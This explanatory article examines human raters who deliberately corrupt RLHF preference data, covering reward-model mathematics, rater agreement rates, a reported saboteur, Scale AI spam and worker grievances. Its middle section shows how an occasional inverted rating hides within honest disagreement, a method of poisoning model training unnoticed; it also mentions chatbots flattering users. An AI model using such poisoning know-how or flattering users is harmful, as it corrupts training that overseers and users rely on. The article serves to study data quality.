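# Deliberately bad ratings by the contractors who train language models

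## How a contractor's rating becomes training data

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay people to judge what those programs write. Usually, a contractor reads a request and two possible responses and picks the better one. The company gathers thousands of these choices and trains its model to write more responses like the ones people picked. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. It relies on contractors trying to pick the better response, but Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an anonymous contractor who sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. How much harm such a choice can do depends on what the company does with it.

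### From the screen to the dataset

The basic unit of this work is the *comparison*, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a rater's choice of the better one. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) uses leaked documents to describe the work at OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt that a real ChatGPT user typed, sometimes below a short summary of that user's past requests. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses.

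In an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one Google rater described getting a prompt and two sample responses, choosing the response that better fitted the guidelines, and rating it for violations of those guidelines. Another rater at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response.

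The company that buys the data and the vendor that supplies it agree on the guidelines beforehand, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026). *Writing great instructions*, a guide from Mercor, a vendor that hires raters for OpenAI's models, lists the usual contents as background, task rules, a style guide, a grading rubric and examples. Some guidelines leave nearly everything to taste. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) told raters to favour whichever answer they would personally prefer to receive from the chatbot. Hardly any choice is provably wrong under such a rule, so dishonest ratings are hard to detect.

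Raters sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. In 2023 Lambert's raters used a slider from 1 (A much better) to 8 (B much better), which had no midpoint, so they had to choose 4 or 5 for a tie. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and could add a note. Developers can discard much of this detail before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recorded how strongly each of Anthropic's raters preferred a response, threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight.

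One task can also produce many comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every pair within a ranking became a comparison, so a single task produced between 6 and 36. A rater who reversed a ranking of nine would have reversed all 36 comparisons.

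Often the rater must also justify the choice in writing. OpenAI released a dataset of people's rankings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each record holds a conversation, the rater's ordering of several responses and a short rationale. One rater called two responses about giving up beef unacceptable because they imposed an opinion. The rationale is useful to the people who check the work, but the usual training formula, given below, does not include it.

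The people who check contractors' ratings are often contractors too. Cox reports that OpenAI's projects employ reviewers to check other contractors' submissions. At GlobalLogic, which employs many of Google's raters, other raters receive the same cases after the first rater has finished, and they meet to settle any differences. The worker who described this process to the Guardian said that the more domineering rater tended to win.

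The vendor then delivers the data, typically in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a small contract lasts six weeks and is worth about $500,000. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, so some bad ratings are discarded along with good ones. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never gets into a final model.

### Who employs the rater

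In 2022, laboratories dealt with their raters fairly directly. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues recruited raters on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. About 20 of their Mechanical Turk workers produced roughly 80% of the data from that platform.

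Recent reporting shows longer hiring chains. Mercor and similar vendors hire the contractors who work on ChatGPT, on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, has found people for Project Lily and that some assignments pay more than $50 an hour. Google's raters work for GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, and their wages started at $16 an hour in 2025.

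A rater at the end of such a chain may not know who the client is. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* is by a rater who had worked for several of these intermediaries and never learned which company's product the ratings were shaping. Vendors don't have to tell raters who the client is, and raters are unlikely to find out because projects run under code names and come with little information beyond the task. Other raters know the client but not the purpose of their ratings. One GlobalLogic rater had no idea how anyone would use her work, and Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A rater who wants to damage a model therefore often cannot tell whether a given choice will train that model, test it, or go unused.

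### The reward model

When a comparison does go into training, its first stop is usually a *reward model*. This is a second model, normally a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced, which gives each response a single number: a score that predicts what raters prefer. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

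Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. For each comparison, the computer calculates a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the reward model slightly to reduce it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The push on the gap between the two scores equals one minus the probability that the reward model had given to the rater's choice. This is 0.27 towards A if the rater chose A and 0.73 towards B if the rater chose B, so choosing B moves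 the scores almost three times as far as choosing A.

The larger push from an unexpected rating doesn't give a saboteur, a rater who chooses the worse response on purpose, extra influence overall, because the pushes balance. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, their combined push (73 × 0.27) equals that of the 27 who choose B (27 × 0.73), and the gap stays at 1. A well-fitted reward model's predictions therefore match the proportion of raters who chose each response. Bai and colleagues checked this on real data and found that score gaps predicted raters' choices very accurately when the reward model had trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly too cautiously when harmlessness comparisons were included.

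### From scores to a trained model

The language model in training, called the *policy*, can learn from the reward model by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No human looks at these responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage, so the raters' earlier choices governed how a great deal of new text was scored.

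Left alone, the policy would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Suppose a response scores 2.0, the policy is now 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, and β is 0.1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the response counts for 1.7. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β limits how far any set of comparisons, honest or not, can move the policy from the starting model.

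Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with the quantity from the penalty, which is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the policy than under the starting model. Each comparison then directly raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still wins out in practice, while conceding that the reasons are hard to quantify.

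### What people still compare in 2026

Both methods also work with comparisons made by a language model, and this has reduced the human share of the work. Lambert divides post-training, the later training of a language model, into three kinds. In instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, machine-written text has largely replaced human writing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used for mathematics and code, the reward comes from checking the answer. Human comparisons remain in preference training, where Lambert describes a mixed picture in which academic work gets comparable results from machine-made preferences, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

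*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) considers language models more reliable than human raters on mathematics and coding problems, because the raters may not be experts. Its pipeline had people verify a core set of comparisons, then used that set to guide language models in labelling more. In a test that relabelled the core set, guided models matched the original labels more often than either unguided models or new human raters did. Such a pipeline needs fewer people, but an error in the core labels could spread to labels that no person checks.

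Human raters now mostly judge what a program cannot check. Project Lily's raters look at whether ChatGPT flatters its users or talks about itself as if it were human, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Other contractors write tasks instead of comparing responses. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes a project run by the vendor Handshake AI in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers have written tasks based on their own occupations. Developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of a current model's comparisons came from people.

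### One rater per comparison

A buyer of human comparisons must decide how many people should rate each one, a number the trade calls *overlap*. With an overlap of three, two honest raters can outvote one bad one. Much preference data has an overlap of one, so a bad rating can't be outvoted. *MultiPref*, a research dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is unusual in having four ratings for each. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses another dataset, in which most comparisons had a single rater. The paper's experiments needed at least two raters per comparison, and only a small part of the data qualified.

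Cost is the main reason for not having several contractors rate the same comparison, since three ratings could instead cover three different comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, a modest gain for three times the labour. Bai and colleagues openly took the other approach, hoping that a large and varied dataset would work as well as a smaller one with more checking.

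Without a vote, the reward model averages the raters' choices during training. Several hundred raters might each judge a different pair of responses, one of which flatters the user, so that each pair gets only one rating. If 73% of the raters choose the response without flattery, and the pairs have little else in common, the reward model learns to score flattering responses about 1 point lower in general, by the same balance of pushes as before. Other raters' choices on similar pairs can therefore correct one rater's mistake.

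### How often honest raters agree

This correction is often needed even when everyone is honest. The *agreement rate* is how often two raters, or a rater and a trusted reviewer, make the same choice on the same comparison. Raters who chose by flipping a coin would agree 50% of the time.

| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Raters with each other | 72% |
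| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Raters who supplied the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | A separate group of raters, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Anthropic's researchers with their raters | about 63% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Raters with themselves, three days later | 68.0% |

The figures up to 2022 concern models long out of date, but newer figures look similar. Human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 samples. The ten people behind the 2026 figure disagreed with their own earlier choices about a third of the time, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way because there were only 75 comparisons. They kept their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better.

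Much of the disagreement between raters comes from close calls. In the 2020 study, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. They reached 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Agreement is also a weaker sign of quality than it looks. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) that raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way, and that agreement may not mean much for matters of preference.

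Honest raters disagree often enough to give a saboteur cover. Suppose they agree with each other 73% of the time. Someone who always inverts the choice would agree with them 27% of the time, and someone who chooses at random would agree 50% of the time. A reviewer could spot either one, given enough comparisons that other raters had also judged. But a rater who inverts one choice in ten, regardless of how close the call is, would still agree about 68% of the time. That is higher than the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters they had picked.

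## What is documented about raters who choose bad answers on purpose

The only person on record as having deliberately chosen bad answers is an anonymous contractor whom Cox quotes in his article of 22 September 2026 for the technology news site 404 Media. The contractor had worked on models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage the models' training. They felt guilty about the work at first, and said they would either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or choose the worst output on purpose.

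A *random rating* ignores the responses, so with two to choose from, it reverses the honest choice half the time. An *inverted rating* is the opposite of what the rater really thinks, so it reverses the honest choice every time. It isn't clear how often the contractor did either. Cox writes "sometimes", but the contractor's own "either... or", read literally, would mean they never rated honestly. The *flip rate* is the share of comparisons whose recorded choice is the reverse of the honest one. It would be 75% for someone who never rated honestly and split the work evenly between the two habits, and 7.5% for someone who worked like that one day in ten and honestly on the other nine.

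The inverted ratings in the confession are hard to explain without a wish to do harm, whereas the random ones could come from boredom as easily as from hostility. Inverting ratings saves little or no time, because a rater has to read both responses to pick the worse one reliably, and on some projects must then write a justification for the wrong choice. A rater who only wanted the money would do better to click at random. The evidence is a little weaker because the word "worst" is in square brackets in the published quotation, which normally means that the journalist supplied it, though Cox's own summary has the same meaning.

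The contractor wasn't sure that any of this mattered, since hundreds of other people were rating too, "but it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." This was a guess, because the contractor had no obvious way of knowing what became of the ratings. Cox does not name any of the companies, and he reports no examination of the ratings and no measured effect on a model. An anonymous source can exaggerate, and one person's account can't show how common the practice is. But a rater who confesses under their own name would probably lose the job, so the silence of other raters isn't good evidence that they are all honest.

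Searches of news published since then have found retellings of the article, such as the one in International Business Times, but no second rater who admits first-hand to sabotage. The searches did not cover workers' forums such as Reddit, where an anonymous admission would be easiest to make.

A much larger figure comes from a survey of office workers who use AI, not contractors who rate it. The Bulgarian article *Gen Z саботират изкуствения интелект в офиса* describes the survey, by the AI vendor Writer and a research firm, in which 29% of 1,200 workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI. The survey counted acts such as pasting confidential information into public chatbots, using unapproved tools, and knowingly leaving poor AI output uncorrected. The 29% is not an estimate of how many raters are saboteurs.

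### The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI

Most of Cox's article is about people other than the saboteur. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, and he distinguishes them from the saboteur. Cox doesn't report that a rater sabotaged ChatGPT, though the headline, which is about OpenAI, might suggest it to someone who reads no further. The saboteur may or may not have worked on OpenAI's models.

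The three described raters using AI to do their rating for them. Two knew of people who had lost their work over it, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Workers post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether they are looking at AI output, and the answer is usually yes. One of the three had used AI this way and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The rater told him they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

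According to an internal document, more than ten thousand contractors worked on some OpenAI projects. Cox does not say how many people were dismissed, and reports only one contractor's remark that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Dividing one saboteur by ten thousand contractors would not give a rate of sabotage, because nobody knows whether the saboteur was among them or how many other saboteurs kept quiet.

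A rating produced by a chatbot is also a different kind of bad data from an inverted one. The chatbot will often choose the response that an honest person would have chosen, and it may even do better on mathematics and code, as the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 believe. But the buyer loses an independent opinion. Project Lily pays people to notice when ChatGPT flatters its users. If a rater hands that judgement to a chatbot that tends to flatter, the comparison will reinforce the fault it was supposed to correct, even if the rater doesn't intend this or know about it.

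### Spam at Scale AI

In the best documented case of bad contractor data on a large scale, the motive was money. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published Sam Blum's investigation of Scale AI's work for Google. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises its main finding, that unqualified contractors had flooded the effort to train Google's Gemini with "spammy behavior".

Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, gives a fuller account of Blum's findings. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with experts in the relevant fields. According to the internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024. Many had no advanced degree, although the work often called for one. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributions, told Inc. that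 nobody ran background checks or verified degrees. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, who then spammed every task.

Many of the spammers still got paid because there weren't enough reviewers to catch them. Some who were caught came back through a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Scale responded in part by sending memos that told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect machine-written text.

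A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." This implies that there was spam to remove. The disagreement is about how much of it reached Google, which Landymore doesn't know. The figure of 800 is one former worker's recollection, and there is no total to compare it to, so it doesn't show what share of contributors were spamming.

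Nothing in Landymore's account suggests that anyone wanted to make Gemini worse. "People made so much money," a former contributor told Inc., which is enough to explain the spam. Spammers had no stake in whether the model improved, and would presumably have submitted good work if that had been quicker.

Spam is easier to see in written work than in comparison ratings. A reviewer can recognise a page of gibberish immediately, but a spammer on a comparison task only has to click one of two buttons, and about half of those clicks will match the honest choice. If Scale struggled to keep up with obvious gibberish, it would have found careless clicking even harder to catch. Those clicks would look the same in the data as the random ratings of Cox's saboteur.

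### Sorting the cases

Well before chatbots needed raters, researchers were classifying bad workers on crowdsourcing platforms, where anyone can sign up for small paid tasks. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to complete a 34-question survey. They left many of the platform's quality controls off so that people would behave as they normally did. 432 workers failed at least one of the survey's two simple attention checks. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave perfect answers. Five experts then read the responses of the other 665 workers and sorted them into five types.

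| Type | What the survey workers did | Nearest case among people who train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible workers | Took part without meeting the stated requirements | Scale contributors without the degrees that clients wanted |
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish, or pasted the same answer everywhere | Scale's spammers; a rater who clicks at random |
| Rule breakers | Gave partly useful answers, such as fewer keywords than the five required | Raters who overlook part of the guidelines |
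| Smart deceivers | Gave irrelevant answers that kept to the required format | Raters who disguise their use of AI; a saboteur who picks the worse response |
| Gold standard preys | Answered properly but failed an attention check | Careful raters who slip on a test question |

Rule breakers and fast deceivers together made up more than 70% of the 665. Smart deceivers were about 13%, but buyers of comparisons should worry about them most because attention checks often miss them. Among the 233 workers who passed both checks but gave flawed answers, more than 20% were smart deceivers. Smart deceivers also took longer on the survey than fast deceivers, so a reviewer who looks only for suspicious speed would miss many of them.

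A saboteur fits this scheme only by behaviour. Gadiraju and colleagues open with the idea that malicious workers either sabotage a task or rush through it for money, but none of their five types requires a wish to do harm. Their definition of a malicious worker is someone with ulterior motives that depart from what the person running the task asked for, which covers spite and greed alike. They also calculate a score for each worker's "maliciousness":

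M = 1 − (acceptable answers / answers assessed)

The score measures how bad a worker's answers are. A worker with two acceptable answers out of seven scores 0.71, while one who honestly misunderstood all seven questions would score 1, the maximum. The paper acknowledges that answers alone cannot reveal what a worker intended, so its percentages don't show how many raters are saboteurs. A survey that paid workers 20 cents each and had most of its controls turned off is also a poor guide to projects that screen their raters and pay some of them $50 an hour.

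In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) hired crowd workers through one task to attack another, and found that roughly a third were willing to do what the attack required. These workers had no grudge and acted for pay, which suggests that raters need not feel guilty or angry to commit sabotage. The experiment did not involve training a language model, however, and no known report describes anyone paying raters to spoil comparisons.

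### Haste, misunderstanding and taste

Plenty of bad ratings come from people who are trying to do the job properly, some of whom don't have enough time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, called Victoria in the article, who took a contract for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she began, the client drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, so she had to compete with more people for work. A rater in her position who skims two long responses and goes with a first impression will make mistakes, probably mostly when the responses are close in quality or an error is buried deep in the text. She would still pick the better response more often than chance, and far more often than someone who deliberately picks the worse one.

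Other raters don't understand what the client wants. SlashGear quotes an AI worker who complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Misunderstanding, unlike haste, produces the same error repeatedly. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down flattery, and one rater thinks this includes ordinary politeness, that rater will sincerely keep rejecting the polite response, and the ratings on those pairs could look deliberately bad. Unlike a saboteur, this rater would presumably stop after being corrected.

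Raters who honestly hold minority tastes are the hardest to tell from saboteurs, since they may have made no mistake to correct. Gadiraju and colleagues faced a similar problem with survey questions that have several valid answers. They left subjective answers out of their maliciousness score because they could not reliably judge any of them unacceptable. Many comparisons present the same difficulty, especially under guidelines like Lambert's that leave the choice to personal taste.

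If 73 in 100 raters prefer the longer response in a set of pairs where both responses are accurate, an honest rater who always prefers the shorter one will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 27% of the time. A saboteur who shares the majority's preference but inverts every choice will also pick the shorter response every time, so the two raters' records on these pairs will be identical. Their records will differ only on pairs where the choice isn't a matter of taste, such as when one response gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong. The saboteur will then pick the wrong sum while the honest rater picks the correct one, unless the saboteur rates sums honestly and inverts only matters of taste.

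## Why a rater would do it

A rater's choices seldom show why the rater made them, so most evidence about motives comes from what raters tell journalists, unions and academics. Many describe guilt, anger or boredom, any of which could plausibly lead to bad ratings, but only the saboteur in Cox's article admits to picking worse responses on purpose.

### Guilt

In April 2026 the Guardian published interviews with ten people who had worked for Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to recruit people to train AI. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that most of them believed they had been training their own replacements. One, an artist, described "internalised shame and guilt" at helping to automate the work they had hoped to do, and was also angry at the system.

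Others felt uneasy about the tasks themselves. Seven of the ten had searched strangers' Facebook and Instagram accounts and tagged people by name, and some of the accounts belonged to under-18s. A source at Scale AI said workers didn't look at private accounts. In the article's closest example of guilt changing the data, one worker tried to complete these assignments using only photographs of celebrities and public figures. A client who wanted pictures of ordinary people would have received a narrower set. But the worker was trying to spare strangers and doesn't seem to have wanted to spoil the model.

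Many American data workers believe that training AI eliminates jobs. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 of them and 15 interviews. In the survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is a campaign group, so the people who answered may be unhappier than most. Someone can also believe that their work will eliminate jobs without feeling guilty about it.

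Guilt about AI could make ratings worse or better, depending on what the rater fears. A rater who fears that AI will become good enough to take people's jobs has some reason to make it worse, but one who fears that it will spread disinformation has a reason to be careful, because choosing a false response would teach the model to produce more like it. In the union's survey, 74% of workers worried about disinformation, and 52% thought they were helping to replace other workers. Only Cox's contractor reports both guilt and sabotage.

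### Grievance

Raters complain about their treatment more often and in more detail than they mention guilt. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, took 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. Her essay *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), which WIRED co-published, describes a first project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. She got ten hours a week for two weeks before it ended one morning without notice. She had hoped to earn $500 to $1,000 a week on the next project, but it kept failing to start, and by 1 December she had made $180.

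On a later project, reviewers scored Fowler's video captions from 1 to 5. Most people seemed to get about 2, and managers threatened to remove anyone who consistently scored lower. Annotators got feedback to write "maroon" instead of "red", or "a t-shirt" instead of "t-shirt". Fowler says scores fell however hard people worked, and she guesses that 95% of the annotators hated their much younger managers. The essay is comic, so the 95% shouldn't be taken literally, but other raters also complain about unexplained scores.

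AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 66% of the workers they surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Someone on those terms who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn less than $12 an hour.

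Some workers say they weren't paid for tasks they completed. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes one who earned $20 to $30 on Outlier, then received an email saying they had broken the rules, and never got the money.

The best documented pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor closed a large project for Meta called Musen. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and that several had recently heard it would run until the end of the year. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates the announcement to 11 November. Mercor blamed "project scope changes" and soon offered people places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

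One contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. If so, the move was a 24% pay cut for the same work. In its email, Mercor presented the lower rate as a trade-off for steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which parts. Ngo reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had always described Musen as temporary.

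Some Musen contractors ranked the outputs of different models, so people with a recent grievance were in a position to spoil comparisons. Some were certainly angry. One of them said they had wanted to boycott Nova but needed the guaranteed income "even if it's demoralizing". Fowler describes furious Reddit posts in which workers named secret projects, breaching their non-disclosure agreements. None of these accounts mentions anyone rating badly in revenge.

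Most dismissals make sabotage harder, because a rater who loses access to a project can't submit any more ratings to it. The risk is greater when a vendor angers raters and then rehires them, as Mercor did, or when angry raters move to another platform. Fowler joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

### Indifference

Other raters don't care about the work. On Fowler's first project, managers told the raters that their creative minds were invaluable, then asked them to justify their scores by copying phrases from the guidelines. An Outlier worker told Down they wondered why anyone needed labelled pictures of dead animals. The contractor who found "no joy" in training OpenAI's models got a chatbot to do some of the work.

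Indifference can explain random ratings, but it is unlikely to explain inverted ones, which take more effort. It is also probably the least reported of these motives, because bored raters have less to tell journalists than angry ones do.

### Whether unhappy people do worse work

Comparing the work of happy and unhappy raters wouldn't show whether their feelings affect it, because the conditions that make raters unhappy also make good work harder. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they hadn't had enough training for. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. These workers would make more mistakes even if they were happy. To isolate the effect of a feeling, a researcher has to change what workers feel without changing the task.

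In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) varied what they told about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers about the purpose of labelling medical images. They told one group that it was labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers. They told a control group nothing about the purpose. They didn't tell a third group the purpose either, but said that its labels would be discarded. The group that thought it was helping medical researchers labelled more images than the control group, with no significant change in quality. The group that was told its labels would be discarded labelled about as many images as the control group, but less well.

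Many raters are in much the same position as the control group, since they don't know who the client is or what the ratings are for. Few are told that their work will be thrown away. But Lambert believes buyers may never use millions of dollars' worth of comparisons, and if raters knew this, some might start to work like the third group and rate more carelessly. The experiment isn't evidence that they would give wrong ratings deliberately, because a worker who has stopped concentrating will also label cells badly.

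We can also learn little about guilt from these results. A rater who feels guilty may find the job meaningful but regret its effects, whereas Chandler and Kapelner compared work that seemed useful with work that seemed pointless, and gave nobody a reason to think the work was harmful.

In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton (2016) tested pay cuts in an online market where people choose small tasks from buyers who are usually anonymous. Workers quickly came to see their first wage as the normal one and reacted to a proposed cut by quitting, rather than treating each task as a separate sale and taking whatever the next one paid. They were less likely to object if the cut came with a reasonable explanation. When the explanation was unreasonable, Chen and Horton found "some evidence" that the quality of later work fell.

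In another version of the experiment, Chen and Horton lowered the wage without asking workers whether they wanted to continue. Nobody quit over the cut, and quality did not appear to suffer. This is fairly good evidence against widespread retaliation, because the angriest workers hadn't left, so their departure can't explain the good work. But workers may have been less angry about the cut because they didn't have to decide whether to accept it.

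Musen's raters did have to decide whether to accept, because Nova was a separate offer. Going by the experiment, some would have refused it, and those who accepted but thought Mercor's explanation was an excuse might have worked less carefully. But quitting is easy when a job consists of small tasks and there are plenty of others. It's much harder for someone who relies on a project to pay the rent, so more resentful people may stay on a rating project than stayed on Chen and Horton's tasks.

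The research that deals most directly with sabotage is *Sabotage In The Workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002), which classified acts of sabotage by cause rather than running an experiment. Injustice was the most common cause. Unfair pay, unfair procedures and disrespectful treatment added up, and more injustice went along with more severe sabotage. Fowler's account includes all three, in the form of falling wages, baffling scores and managers who told angry people to be positive.

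Ambrose and colleagues started from sabotage and worked back to its causes, so their study doesn't show how often people in her position become saboteurs. Suppose that 10,000 raters work on a project, 5,000 of them feel badly treated, and ten become saboteurs, nine of them because of the bad treatment. Injustice would then have caused 90% of the sabotage, yet 4,991 of the 5,000 raters who felt badly treated would have sabotaged nothing.

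People's responses also depended on the kind of injustice. Those who had suffered disrespect were more likely to retaliate, while those who felt short-changed were more likely to try to even things up. A rater whose pay has dropped by a quarter could do that by putting in a quarter less effort, which would produce hasty ratings instead of inverted ones.

Saboteurs also tended to target whoever had wronged them. *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment* (Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker, 2008) found a similar pattern among 358 customer service workers. Those whom customers treated worse reported more sabotage against customers, even after accounting for injustice within their own organisation. So a bad rating is an odd way to get back at a vendor. Mercor set the pay on Nova, but a bad rating would damage Meta's model. Mercor would suffer only if Meta noticed, and it might well then trace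 the ratings and remove the rater. Sabotage makes more sense for someone who blames the AI company or objects to the model itself, as a rater who feels guilty might.

Anger also tends to produce a different kind of act from deliberately bad rating. *Two Images Of Workplace Sabotage* (Seabright, Ambrose and Schminke, 2011) describes sabotage driven by outrage as a single extreme act that attracts attention. A rater who sabotages comparisons has to make hundreds of small bad choices, and this only works if nobody notices. The furious messages in capital letters that Fowler saw in her project's Slack channel fit the paper's description much better.

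### What aggrieved raters do instead

Hostility to AI is probably not enough to make someone a saboteur. *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025) is an anonymous account by a worker who was "horrified and fascinated" by generative AI and applied for the job out of a "know-your-enemy impulse". Over the next 18 months their pay fell in steps from $40 an hour to $25, and to about $14 for extra time on a task. They also lost a team leader they admired. Yet that team leader had told them that their work was high quality but took too long. One night, in the middle of another unpaid training session, they stopped and never went back. They were relieved to no longer be contributing so directly to the harm they believed the big AI companies were causing.

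The essay is one person's account of their own conduct, and a rater who had sabotaged their work could have written the same essay without mentioning it. But it shows that a rater can feel guilty, hold grievances and dislike AI, and still do good work by the vendor's measure.

Financial need is one reason such people carry on working properly. Most of the Outlier workers Down interviewed were still accepting assignments, and one said that many of them "really tried to make the best of a bad situation". In the union's survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Workers elsewhere can be worse off. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed people who do small online tasks, including labelling data for AI, and found that 83% did it mainly because they needed the money. They made about $59 a month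 on average. Someone who can't afford to lose an income has a strong reason not to submit ratings that might lose them the job, although the same need can push people to rush.

Raters with moral objections can sometimes decline a task. "I refuse tasks that contradict my morals," one of the Egyptian workers said. Others complain openly. Fowler posted messages in her project's Slack channel encouraging rebellion. She also responded to the pressure by taking on videos that nobody else wanted, with thick accents and distorted sound, because they kept her in work.

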